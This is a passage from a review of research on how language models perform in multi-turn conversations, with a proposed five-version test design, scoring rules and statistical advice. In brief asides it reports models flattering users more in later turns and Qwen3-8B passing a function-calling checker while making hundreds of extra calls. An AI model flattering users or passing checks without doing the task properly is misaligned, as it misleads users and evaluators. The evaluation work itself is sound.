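The number of turns had no consistent effect. Accuracy on the length limit was 40% in five-turn conversations, 15% with eight turns and 25% with eleven. The content of the conversation seems to matter more. Accuracy in tool choice fell from 98% when the conversation involved two tools to 64% with five. For bookings, accuracy was 85% when the user changed their mind and 91% when they mentioned other people's reservations.

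GPT-5 wrote the single-turn and multi-turn versions from separate instructions, so the requests themselves may differ, as well as their context. The paper also contains errors. Its significance test for bookings uses a multi-turn accuracy of 92.4%, but the nine models' scores average 86.1%. In a printed example, a user books for 7 pm and mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm, and the paper lists 6 pm as the correct answer. The two columns are probably swapped, but if the answer key contains the same mistake, some correct replies were marked wrong.

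### Science questions after other conversation

Hankache and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 self-contained, graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Before each question, they placed up to 64,000 tokens of replayed history, either strangers' chats or other quiz questions with their answers.

In the quiz version, the first message explained the task and the answer format. The last message sometimes repeated this explanation. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 64,000 tokens of questions on subjects such as law and history.

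| Model | Question alone | Instructions only at the start | Instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 54.5 | 46.0 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 35.5 | 51.0 |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6 | 12.8 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1 | 20.5 | 41.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2 | 19.0 | 36.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 36.5 | 31.5 | 34.5 |

Gemini Flash lost 73% of its score, the figure highlighted in the paper's abstract, and fell to 12.8%. That is about half of what guessing would give, so the model can't simply have got worse at science. When the researchers read the replies, they found that the main problem was formatting, as models often chose the right option but wrote it in a form the scoring program couldn't read. The largest drops therefore show that models forgot an instruction about format, which is a real failure but a different one from answering incorrectly.

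When the instructions were repeated, the models lost only 1 to 5 points. They lost 1 to 7 points after 64,000 tokens of other people's chats, where the instructions always came right before the question. Unrelated history lowered these older models' scores slightly by itself, and much more when it separated the question from instructions the model still needed.

Graf and colleagues also asked complete questions after other conversation, but the conversation was on related topics and a judge compared whole answers. Nine of the ten models wrote worse answers in conversation than when given the question alone. The exception was Qwen 3 8B, whose conversational answers won 53.2% of the comparisons. GPT-5.2 was close to even at 47.6%, and Olmo 3.1 32B did worst at 34.0%.

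A win rate does not measure how much worse the losing answers were. On the same conversations, GPT-5 Chat's win rate against GPT-4's answers fell by only 5 points, from 88.5% to 83.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose by 2.4 points. All of the final questions could be answered without the history, so these results show how earlier conversation affects answer quality and do not test memory.

Training data seems to explain part of the gap. When Graf and colleagues trained an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 synthetic conversations, its win rate against its own single-turn answers rose from 30.1% to 42.9%, but its score on a single-turn instruction-following test fell from 81.3% to 76.7%. Another method, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, raised the win rate by 6 points with almost no loss on the single-turn test.

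### When later questions are different questions

Munnangi and Savage tested five models on 238 threads with 948 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients. GPT-4o compared each reply with the doctor's and scored it 100 if correct, 50 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. In a control experiment, they replaced the tested model's earlier replies with the doctors' replies.

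| Model | First question | Third question | Third question, after doctors' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

GPT-5's score fell 16 points from the first question to the third, but the questions themselves also changed. With better earlier replies, its score fell another 9 points. Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the decline occurred because follow-up questions are harder.

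The control makes it unlikely that GPT-5's mistakes caused the drop. It doesn't prove that harder questions caused it, because the model had to use a conversation in both versions. The doctors' replies averaged 62 words, compared with 386 for GPT-5's, so the control removed a lot of explanation that the model might have built on. A consolidated prompt for each third question would have shown how hard the question was without a conversation.

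The grading may also be harsher on later turns. Patients sometimes write only something like "That makes sense", and the doctor adds a warning in reply. A model that doesn't give the same warning loses points.

Munnangi and Savage also report that errors spread from turn to turn. GPT-5 answered wrongly 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer, but only 6.3% of the time after a correct one. The same pattern would appear if some patients' cases were difficult throughout.

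### Whether single-turn rankings survive

Even if single-turn scores are too high, they could still be useful for choosing between models, provided that the order stays the same. A common measure of this is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

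Huang, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on opening messages and on later turns, for the 15 models they tested on both. The opening messages were taken or rewritten from WildChat. A judge model checked each reply against rules such as not flattering the user. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra broke the fewest rules in both settings. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place to 11th and 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech much more often in later turns. For 15 models, a correlation of 0.73 implies squared rank differences totaling about 151, and these two models account for up to 100 of that.

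The violation rates also rose, from 13.8% to 20.1% for Grok-4.7 and from 19.2% to 24.0% for GPT-6-Astra, but this isn't a multi-turn gap, because the researchers chose conversations in which ChatGPT had behaved well at first and then broken a rule. They also counted a rule as broken if any of a model's several replies broke it. Some models may have copied ChatGPT's tone, since they saw its real replies in the history.

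*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports the same correlation, 0.73, between safety scores on single requests and in conversations. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth place on single requests to first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. So on conduct and safety, single-turn rankings predict multi-turn rankings fairly well, but an individual model's rank can change a lot.

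Coding rankings changed much more in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, who gave 11 agents 72 tasks and up to eight turns per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of six agents solved within a given number of turns.

| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 76.4 | 80.6 |
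| GLM-5.3 | 19.4 | 37.5 | 63.9 | 65.3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 80.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1 | 27.8 | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5 | 38.9 | 70.8 | 81.9 |

GPT-6-Astra ranked ninth after one turn and first after eight. Across all 11 agents, the rank correlation between the first and last columns is about 0.15. However, the one-turn score isn't a single-turn benchmark score, because the user may open with a vague complaint, and 22 of the tasks contain a second bug that the user reports only later.

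Wu and colleagues also gave the four leading agents 42 ordinary single-turn tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 78.6% of them, Claude Opus 5 64.3%, GPT-6-Astra 61.9% and Grok-4.6 59.5%. Fable's 14-point lead had disappeared by the eighth turn of the conversations, although its score includes some tasks it refused. The final order of the four means little, since only four tasks out of 72 separate first from last.

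### Multi-turn tests without a single-turn version

Some benchmarks contain only multi-turn conversations, so they can rank models but cannot measure the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one conversation, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and asks more than 40 turns later for flowers that are easy to grow. A model that suggests lilies fails because they are poisonous to cats.

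GPT-5.5 did best, but it met every requirement in only 41.1% of its replies. With partial credit, it scored 77.2%. The scores are low partly because Ye and colleagues used difficulty as one criterion when they picked the tasks from 1,340 candidates.

No model was best at all six skills in the benchmark. Grok 4.5 scored 90.0% at combining facts that the user had revised, but 48.9% at recalling details mentioned in passing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.8% and 68.0% on the same two skills. Rank correlations between the skills ranged from 0.47 to 0.90, so even a single multi-turn score may not predict how well a model handles a particular kind of conversation.

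Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* tests whether models keep following early instructions, use what the user has told them, edit earlier drafts reliably and stay consistent with their own replies. Muse Spark has the highest score at 75.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro 69.2%, but the leaderboard ranks all three as tied because their margins of error overlap. The newest dated entry is from March 2026, so the leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6-Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

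These scores are also hard to interpret as failure rates, because Scale Labs kept only conversations that at least three of six models from 2024 had failed. Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.1 scored 63.4% with reasoning and 51.2% in its instant version. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% without reasoning but 37.2% with maximum reasoning, and the leaderboard includes no explanation for the drop.

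### Newer models and larger models

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* ran old and new models on the same sharded tasks, which makes it one of the cleaner comparisons over time. GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 19.3 points from its single-message score. Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7, while the open models DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B lost 21.1 and 22.4. The newest models still had most of GPT-4o's gap. Grok 4.5 had the highest single-message score of the five but not the smallest gap.

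The losses were large for every model on tool calls and database queries, and smallest on summaries. Losses on Python and mathematics varied more between models. Progress also varies with the kind of change the user makes, since GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.1 on Tack and colleagues' mathematics conversations.

Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that models have improved most on MultiChallenge at remembering what the user said and keeping to instructions. Editing earlier drafts remained the hardest skill, with an average score of about 38.5% and a best score of 57.5%. In March 2026 they wondered whether overall scores might level off around 66%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark have since passed that. The tasks have no single-turn versions, so it is unclear whether these gains come from better conversation skills or from better models in general.

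Very small models often do badly when information arrives in pieces. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), Qwen3-4B's score fell from 86% to 54% on mathematics, from 78% to 28% on code and from 91% to 37% on database queries when the same task was spread over several turns. *BayesBench* (2026) asked seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to estimate a coin's bias from a series of flips. Receiving the flips over many turns instead of in one message made less difference as the models got larger.

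Larger models don't always lose less. Myung concludes that they do, and on the length limit GPT-4o lost 33 points while GPT-4o-mini lost 69. On tool choice, however, Qwen3-32B lost 53 points and Qwen3-8B only 11. In all three open model families that Graf and colleagues tested, the larger model did worse than the smaller one when each was compared with its own single-turn answers. Size may also matter less than how the developers trained the model. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tests whether models can ask for missing facts in mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini did as well over several turns as in one, but two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, did increasingly worse as the problems got harder.

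### When more turns raise the score

Rontogiannis and colleagues argue that single-turn benchmarks severely underestimate what models can do, because a model can often fix a failed program after a hint. They used 55 programming tasks, each with a list of requirements. An interviewer model compared each attempt with a reference solution, looked at any error messages and wrote hints for the next attempt. With GPT-4.1 mini as the interviewer, the average percentage of requirements met was as follows:

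| Model | Before hints | After hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 |

These results support a weaker claim, because the effect of hints varied by model. Hints moved o4-mini from third place to first, so its initial score understated what it could do with help. But GPT-4.1 mini got worse, and the average across all five models fell from 48.7% to 44.3%. GPT-3.5 had trouble resending a complete program after each hint. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the interviewer, most models gained very little.

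The hints often contained information missing from the task. One hint gave o3-mini the exact name of an Amazon reviews dataset and the function for loading it. All five models improved most on problems with datasets or the programming environment, where a missing name or location can make the task impossible.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the simulated developer also adds information. It sees which tests still fail and reports the most serious visible problem, so the agent can learn about something it missed. Every agent solved many more tasks this way. Both studies show that a first attempt can be a poor estimate of what a model and a helpful user achieve together. Neither put all the feedback into one message, so they don't show whether several turns work better than a single request containing the same information.

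A turn helps when it gives the model useful new information, such as a failing test, and a chance to use it. It makes the task harder when it only adds a detail that could have been in the first message, or replaces an old detail that the model must now ignore. Feedback on a wrong answer can do both, because the wrong answer stays in the history.

How much a helpful turn helps depends on how clearly the user writes. Wu and colleagues compared a developer who always describes the problem clearly and has the right idea about its cause with one who is sometimes vague or mistaken, as real developers are. Their score for a solved task is

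(K + 1 − k) / K,

where K is the maximum number of turns and k is the number used, so with five turns allowed, a fix on the third turn earns 0.6. An unsolved task earns nothing. GPT-6-Astra averaged 0.656 with the clear developer and 0.580 with the realistic one. Claude Opus 5 lost only 0.020, and Kimi-K3 did slightly better with the realistic developer.

Splitting the same information over several turns can also reduce errors. In *BayesBench*, Qwen 3B made its smallest errors when it received 100 coin flips in groups of five to ten per message. Its errors were larger when it received all 100 in one message, and largest when it received one flip per message.

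## How to design a test that measures use of earlier context

Most of the reported gaps are hard to explain because researchers compared only two versions of a task, which often differed in more than one way. Testing the same final message in five versions of the task separates the likely causes. This takes more runs than an ordinary benchmark, but the extra versions are easy to write once the tester has recorded what each message depends on.

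### Recording what each message depends on

Suppose a user is planning a team lunch and sends four messages:

1. "Find us a restaurant for eight people on Friday."
2. "Two of us are vegetarian."
3. "Actually, there will be ten of us."
4. "What will it cost at £30 a head?"

The correct answer to the last message is £300. To label the message, the tester lists every fact that is needed to answer it but missing from it, along with the fact's current value, the turn it came from, who stated it, and any older value it replaced. Here the list has one entry, the party size, which the user changed from eight to ten in turn 3. One entry is enough to make the turn history-dependent. If the numbers are chosen well, different mistakes also produce different answers. For example, a model that missed the correction would answer £240.

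A good test also puts self-contained turns, such as "What is 12% of £300?", late in the conversation to check whether unrelated history distracts the model. EnterpriseMem-Bench has a similar dependency flag but does not include these late self-contained turns.

The tester needs to record whether the user or the model stated each fact, because some messages depend on the model's own replies. For example, "Is the second one open on Friday?" makes no sense without the model's list of restaurants. The final message should also require the model to use a fact, as the question about the bill does, rather than only recall it, as "How many of us are there?" would.

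Testers can turn an existing benchmark task into a conversation by splitting it across several turns (sharding) or by writing earlier turns that lead up to it. The benchmark's checker can then grade the model's answer to the final request.

### Five versions of the final turn

| Version | What the model receives in the lunch example |
|---|---|
| A: message alone | "What will it cost at £30 a head?" |
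| U: user messages only | All four user messages, with a placeholder such as "Acknowledged" after each of the first three |
| F: full history | All four user messages and the model's real replies to the first three |
| C: consolidated prompt | One message saying that the user wanted a table for eight on Friday, has two vegetarian guests, changed the number to ten, and asks what it will cost at £30 a head |
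| O: oracle state summary | "Lunch on Friday for ten people, two of them vegetarian. What will it cost at £30 a head?" |

The model, its settings and the question stay the same in every version. Any instructions about answer format should go in the last message of each version, to prevent the formatting errors that lowered scores in Hankache and colleagues' test. In version O the summary replaces the history, whereas Tack and colleagues added their summary to the history.

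Tannenbaum proposed comparing versions A, U and F. Adding C and O lets testers measure how much of the remaining error is related to conversation.

If each letter stands for the percentage of correct answers, the useful differences are:

- F − A, the withheld-history effect: how much the model gains from having the history at all.
- C − F, the multi-turn gap: how much it loses because the information came over several turns.
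- C − U: the part of that gap that comes from scattering the user's information over several messages.
- U − F: the part that comes from the model's earlier replies.
- O − C: the cost of having to work out which of the user's statements still hold.
- 100 − O: the errors that remain when the model has the right facts in front of it.

The last four add up to all the errors the model makes with the full history:

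100 − F = (100 − O) + (O − C) + (C − U) + (U − F).

Any of the three middle differences can be negative. For example, U − F will be negative if the model's replies contain useful working. The split also depends on the order of the subtractions. Old replies may do more harm when the user's facts are scattered than when they are together, and this formula attributes all of that extra harm to the replies.

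The tester should calculate scores separately for turns that depend on an earlier reply. Version U leaves out the list of restaurants, so a low score on "Is the second one open on Friday?" reflects missing information. For these turns, the tester should also add the relevant part of the reply to the consolidated prompt, or C will lack the same information.

A badly worded consolidated prompt can itself cause errors. If the conversation comes from a benchmark task, you can check for this by also running the original task, as Laban and Hayashi did. The self-contained turns require only A and F, and A − F is the drop in performance caused by the unrelated conversation.

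### Working through a set of scores

Imagine a model that answers 200 history-dependent turns, taken from 40 conversations, with these results:

| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| A: message alone | 6% |
| U: user messages only | 71% |
| F: full history | 58% |
| C: consolidated prompt | 79% |
| O: oracle state summary | 88% |

The withheld-history effect is 52 points, so the history reaches the model and the model uses it. A tester who had run only A and F might therefore have thought the system was working well, despite the multi-turn gap of 21 points. Running only C and F would have revealed a problem but not its cause.

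With the full history, the model gets 42% of the turns wrong. Of those 42 points, 13 come from its earlier replies (71 − 58), 8 from scattered information (79 − 71), 9 from working out what still holds (88 − 79), and 12 from questions it gets wrong even with a correct summary. Because earlier replies account for the largest share, the first thing to try is removing or shortening them once the user has supplied the facts. A running record of the current facts could help with some of the rest, if the application can keep it accurate. A model that is better at the tasks themselves might recover the 12 points, but there is no reason to expect it to recover the other 30.

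If O had been 61% and F still 58%, nearly all the errors would remain even with the facts supplied, so work on memory would be mostly wasted.

The 12 correct answers on version A (6%) are also worth checking. They may be lucky guesses, or the tester may have labelled some self-contained messages as dependent. A score of 40% would suggest that many of the labels are wrong or that the answers are too easy to guess.

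### Where the earlier replies come from

Version F needs replies to the first three messages, and the tester can get them in three ways. A replayed history uses fixed replies from a person or another model. With a scripted user, the tester fixes the user's messages and the tested model writes its own replies. With a user simulator, the simulator writes new user messages in each run and the tested model replies to them.

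| Source of history | Realism | Comparability | Carried-over errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | The model continues a conversation it didn't have | Best: every model gets the same input | None from the tested model |
| Scripted user | The user can't react, and may answer a question nobody asked | Same user messages, different replies | Included |
| Simulated user | The user can react, though perhaps not as a person would | Weakest: the user's messages can differ between models and runs | Included, along with the simulator's errors |

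Testing a model on the same conversations with two of these sources gives an estimate of how much its mistakes harm its later answers. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences*, as part of Choice2Seq, a benchmark that mainly tests whether models can build an answer piece by piece as well as they can pick it from a list. They used 96 dialogues of four to eight user turns about services such as bookings. After every user message, the model had to record what the user wanted to do and which options they had chosen.

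The model received the whole transcript, the latest exchange with its own previous record, or the latest exchange with the correct previous record. Jev and StartLux choose from fixed lists of options, and Qwen3.5-27B is an ordinary language model. The table shows the percentage of correct records.

| Model | What it received | Average over turns | Last turn | Every turn correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
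| Jev | Transcript | 75.3 | 53.1 | 27.1 |
| Jev | Own record | 77.0 | 61.5 | 33.3 |
| Jev | Correct record | 83.2 | 68.8 | 33.3 |
| StartLux | Transcript | 69.7 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| StartLux | Own record | 71.9 | 59.4 | 30.2 |
| StartLux | Correct record | 80.6 | 71.9 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Transcript | 76.3 | 58.3 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Own record | 73.5 | 53.1 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Correct record | 80.0 | 61.5 | 26.0 |

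Replacing a model's own record with the correct one raised its average accuracy by 6 to 9 points, which is how much its carried-over errors had lowered it. Rereading the transcript did not reliably improve accuracy. Compared with using the model's own record, it slightly raised Qwen's average and slightly lowered the other two models' averages.

The last column is the same whether the model is given its own record or the correct one. This is almost bound to happen, because the two records are identical until the model makes its first mistake, and one mistake is enough to fail the whole conversation. A tester who looked only at whole conversations would have concluded that carried-over errors had no effect.

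Wang, Nong and colleagues (2026), in *YANAMI*, made a similar comparison with models that create and edit pictures. In their main test, every earlier picture in the dialogue was the correct one, even if the tested model would have drawn something else. When they put the model's own pictures there instead, the score fell by 5.16% for BAGEL and 3.77% for Qwen-Edit. (The paper uses per cent for both points and relative changes, so it isn't clear which these are.)

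Wang, Nong and colleagues call this a substantial loss, but it is smaller than the 6 to 9 points in Choice2Seq. It probably understates the problem, because only the pictures in the dialogue came from the model. The text was fixed, so a misunderstanding in words could not carry over to later turns.

With correct histories throughout, scores fell from the first picture in each dialogue to the last by 2% for BAGEL and by 6% for two other models. The models' own mistakes can't explain this drop, because the histories contained none, but the later requests may have been harder.

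One of the researchers' methods would also be useful in tests of text models. To find out whether models act on facts they have understood, the researchers kept only the questions that all nine models had answered correctly, then checked whether each model's pictures respected those facts. Using a shared set is fairer than giving each model its own set of correctly answered questions, because a weak model's set would contain mostly easy ones. But the shared set is much smaller. Only 77 of 400 dialogues remained for the user's standing constraints and 66 for corrections.

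A replayed history is the best starting point for the five-version test because it gives every model the same input. Running version F again with a scripted user adds the model's own errors. A simulated user is needed only when the user's next message must depend on the model's reply, for example when the model is supposed to ask for missing details.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

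*SimulatorArena* (2025) gives some reason to trust simulators. It contains 909 conversations in which people worked with a model on math tutoring or document writing, along with their ratings. The best simulators received a profile of the user's background and writing style. Ratings based on these simulators had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human judgments on both tasks.

A later comparison was less favourable to simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the user's role on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people, and the simulators also gave consistently more positive feedback.

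The two results are compatible because a simulator that inflates every agent's score by ten points can still rank the agents in roughly the right order. But a score from a simulated conversation shouldn't serve as an estimate of how often real users will succeed. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier work which found that simulators estimate agents' performance poorly and hide differences between demographic groups.

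Training a user simulator on real conversations seems to reduce its excess cooperation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, reports that when Naous and colleagues trained models to write the human side of real chats, assistants did substantially worse with these simulated users than with assistants that were only told to act as users.

The bias can also work against the tested model. Laban and Hayashi's terse simulated user, for example, may have made their test harder than real use. A simulated user's behaviour depends on both its instructions and the model that follows them. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes an experiment in which identical instructions produced signs of role-play at rates from 0% to 19.4%, depending on which model played the user.

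The same paper points out that the simulated user in τ-bench can't abandon its goal. A real customer may lose patience and leave, or decide not to buy. The simulated user keeps going because its instructions set its goal, so the test can't measure how often an agent drives customers away.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of fidelity. Population-level fidelity means that simulated users match real users in their overall patterns of interaction. Trace-level fidelity means that each simulated conversation preserves the goals, constraints and persona of the real user it is based on. Trace-level fidelity is difficult because the agent being tested may do something the agent in the original conversation didn't, and the simulator has to respond without changing what the user needs.

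A test of earlier context depends mainly on whether the simulated user states every fact on the tester's list. If the simulated user in the lunch example forgets to say that the party has grown to ten, £240 becomes the right answer, but the checker will mark it wrong. A program can catch this omission by searching the user's messages for each fact. Checking whether the simulated user behaves like a person is harder and requires at least a sample of conversations with real people.

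### Scoring each turn or the whole conversation

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* tests whether models call software functions correctly. Each of its multi-turn tasks has a fixed series of user messages and a reference set of calls. A checker compares the software's state and the model's calls with the reference, and the whole task scores zero if the state is wrong or a required call is missing.

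The obvious objection is that one early slip cancels everything after it. A model that makes a mistake in the second of eight turns and handles the other seven perfectly gets the same score as one that fails throughout. The rule also penalises length. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, and the turns are independent, it completes T turns without an error with probability

p^T.

If a task counts as passed only when every turn is correct, a model that gets each turn right 90% of the time would pass 81% of two-turn tasks but only 43% of eight-turn tasks, even if it got no worse as the conversation went on. According to the leaderboard's creators, leading models excel at single-turn calls, while memory and long-horizon reasoning remain open problems. This scoring rule would produce some of the difference between single-turn and multi-turn scores even if models had no trouble with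 memory.

There is still a good case for the rule when turns build on each other. If an agent books the wrong flight in turn 2, a correct hotel booking in turn 3 doesn't fix the trip. Scoring turns separately also means deciding what counts as correct after a mistake. The tester can compare the state with the reference, in which case one error may fail every later turn, or judge whether the model acted correctly given the state it had created.

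The all-or-nothing rule can hide many recoveries from error, as the dialogues in Choice2Seq show. When the three models worked from their own records, 202 conversations contained at least one error. In 107 of these the model later produced a correct record, and in 81 the final record was correct. Lai and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on later states and the rate of recovery alongside the share of perfect conversations, which seems right. Reporting the turn of the first error would also separate models that fail immediately from those that fail late.

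### Exact checkers and model judges

An exact checker is better when the answer is a number, a query result or the state of a program. It is inexpensive to run and gives the same result every time, but it covers only what its designer thought to check. Qwen3-8B passed the Berkeley checker even when it made hundreds of extra calls. Li and colleagues noticed this only because they also recorded the calls.

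Open-ended replies need a human or a model judge, and the judge has to see the conversation. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's scores for whole conversations in MultiChallenge had a rank correlation of 0.49 with human ratings when it was given only each prompt and reply, and 0.61 when it was also given the history. On the shorter MT-Bench conversations, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.66.

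Their own method, SKG-Eval, reached 0.74 and 0.73. It doesn't ask a model for a verdict. A language model extracts short statements from each turn, such as "skipping breakfast slows metabolism", and fixed rules compare every new statement with earlier ones on the same subject. The rules look for negations, opposites and changed numbers, and skip any earlier statement that the user has asked to revise. In a general conversation, the score for a turn is

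Q = 0.5 × relevance + 0.2 × consistency + 0.3 × coherence,

where relevance measures how well the reply addresses the prompt, consistency measures how well its content connects to the earlier conversation, and coherence falls when the rules find a contradiction.

In one of their examples, the assistant later states that skipping breakfast has no effect on metabolic rate. The reply is relevant (0.80) and connected to the earlier discussion (1.00), but a rule detects a contradiction with 0.95 confidence, which leaves a coherence score of 0.05. The formula gives the turn a score of 0.615. Another rule caps the score of any reply with a clear contradiction at 0.40, so the turn fails, and the program reports the two conflicting statements.

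That explanation is more useful to a tester than a bare score, but the method rewards agreement with earlier statements, not truth. A model that repeats the same false claim in every turn does not contradict itself. A model that corrects its own mistake unprompted would probably lose points, even though it should make the correction. Shil and Samui also report that faulty extraction was among the most common causes of error.

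The paper's comparison of six models is weak evidence because it uses only six short test scripts, and two of the models are 0.001 apart. The model judge scored all six between 0.951 and 0.994 out of 1, which illustrates a common problem with judges. SKG-Eval ranked the models exactly as people did. The paper reports a Kendall's τ (another measure of rank correlation) of 0.73 between the judge's ranking and the human ranking, but the scores in the same table give 0.33.

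A judge's task is easier if the tester supplies the list of facts for the turn and asks whether the reply is compatible with each one, rather than asking for an overall score. People should check a sample of those verdicts, including some on wrong replies that sound plausible.

### Counting conversations, not turns

Turns from the same conversation aren't independent observations. If a model misunderstands the user in turn 2, it may get turns 3, 4 and 5 wrong for the same reason. The Choice2Seq results fit this pattern. If errors had been independent at the observed rates, the three models working from their own records would have got every turn right in about 16% to 23% of dialogues. They actually did so in 26% to 33%, so the errors were concentrated in fewer dialogues.

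Treating such turns as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. If each conversation contributes m turns, and r is the correlation between the results of two turns in the same conversation, then n turns are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. In the invented example, 200 turns came from 40 conversations, so m is 5. With a correlation of 0.3, the 200 turns are worth about 91.

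Correlation within a conversation can change the conclusion. The model scored 8 points lower, a net 16 of 200 turns, when the information was scattered across separate user messages than when it was in a consolidated prompt. Suppose the model got 30 turns right only with the consolidated prompt and 14 right only with the separate messages. If all 200 turns were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 1.6 to 14.4 points. If differences in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would run from −1.5 to 17.5 points, and chance could explain the whole effect.

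Testers can resample the conversations instead of estimating r. From 40 conversations, a program draws 40 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps each conversation's turns and all five of its versions together. It recalculates the differences and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Shil and Samui resampled whole conversations this way 1,000 times.

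Sometimes the resampled group has to be larger than a conversation. Lai and colleagues found that a few of their dialogues shared model responses because the inputs were identical. When they kept those dialogues together, the interval for StartLux's gain from correct records widened from 6.7–10.7 points to 5.6–12.0. If a script produced many conversations from each template, as in EnterpriseMem-Bench, the tester should resample templates.

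The tester should also compare results turn by turn, because similar averages can hide large changes. In another experiment by Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B got 28 of 128 items right when it picked a complete answer and 37 right when it built the answer step by step. Only six items were right both ways, so the net gain of nine came from gaining 31 correct answers and losing 22.

Small samples can produce gaps that later disappear. Li and colleagues first tested deleting old reasoning from GLM-Z1-32B on 40 tasks, with three runs of each, and found a drop from 53.3% to 43.3%. On 794 tasks, the drop was 1.3 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.9. Repeated runs give a better estimate for each task but don't increase the number of tasks, so the resampling also has to keep runs of the same task together.

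Repeated runs are most useful for measuring reliability, for which τ-bench reports pass^k, the chance that k separate runs of a task all succeed. For four runs, it would be 80% for a model that always solves the same 80% of the tasks, but 41% for one that has an 80% chance on every task. If a task succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The reported score is the average over all tasks. With a simulated user, this figure also includes variation in what the user says, so the tester should repeat some runs with a fixed script.

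Results also vary with the wording of the instructions. Lai and colleagues tried three versions of a prompt that asked Qwen3.5-27B to write an answer one character at a time. Its accuracy on arithmetic ranged from 7.3% to 28.1%, although every response had the right format. A report should therefore give the result for the worst wording as well as the average. A confidence interval for the worst result requires finding the worst wording again in each resample, because the lowest of several noisy scores is low partly by chance.

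Testing several models on five versions produces many comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. Holm's correction, used by Lai and colleagues and by Shil and Samui, requires stronger evidence for each result as the number of comparisons grows. Choosing one or two main comparisons before running the test also helps.

### What a report should disclose

Tannenbaum argues that the history policy is part of the experimental treatment, and the same is true of several settings that papers often leave out. For example, companies have different rules for old reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, Google warns that leaving out old reasoning can make Gemini's answers worse, whereas DeepSeek advises programmers to discard it. Limits on tool calls can matter even more, as Tack and colleagues found when coding agents scored zero in their experiment.

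Excluded runs are easy to overlook. Li and colleagues removed sessions that failed because of technical faults, which left 1,852 of 2,382 sessions for R1-Distill-14B with its full history. If the model caused some of those faults by repeating calls, excluding those sessions would make it look better than it was.

A reader needs at least the following to interpret or repeat a test:

- the history policy: which messages the model received, who wrote the earlier replies, and whether the application cut, summarised or searched them
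- the exact model version, temperature and reasoning settings, and whether reasoning from earlier turns stayed in the prompt
- the tool budget for each turn and for the whole conversation, and what happened when a model reached it
- the source of the user's messages, including the model and instructions behind any simulator
- the scores for each version of the final turn, with dependent and self-contained turns reported separately
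- the scoring rule for turns and conversations, and how often any model judge agreed with people
- the number of conversations, templates and repeated runs, and which of these the intervals treat as independent
- the number of runs left out, for each model and version, and the reasons
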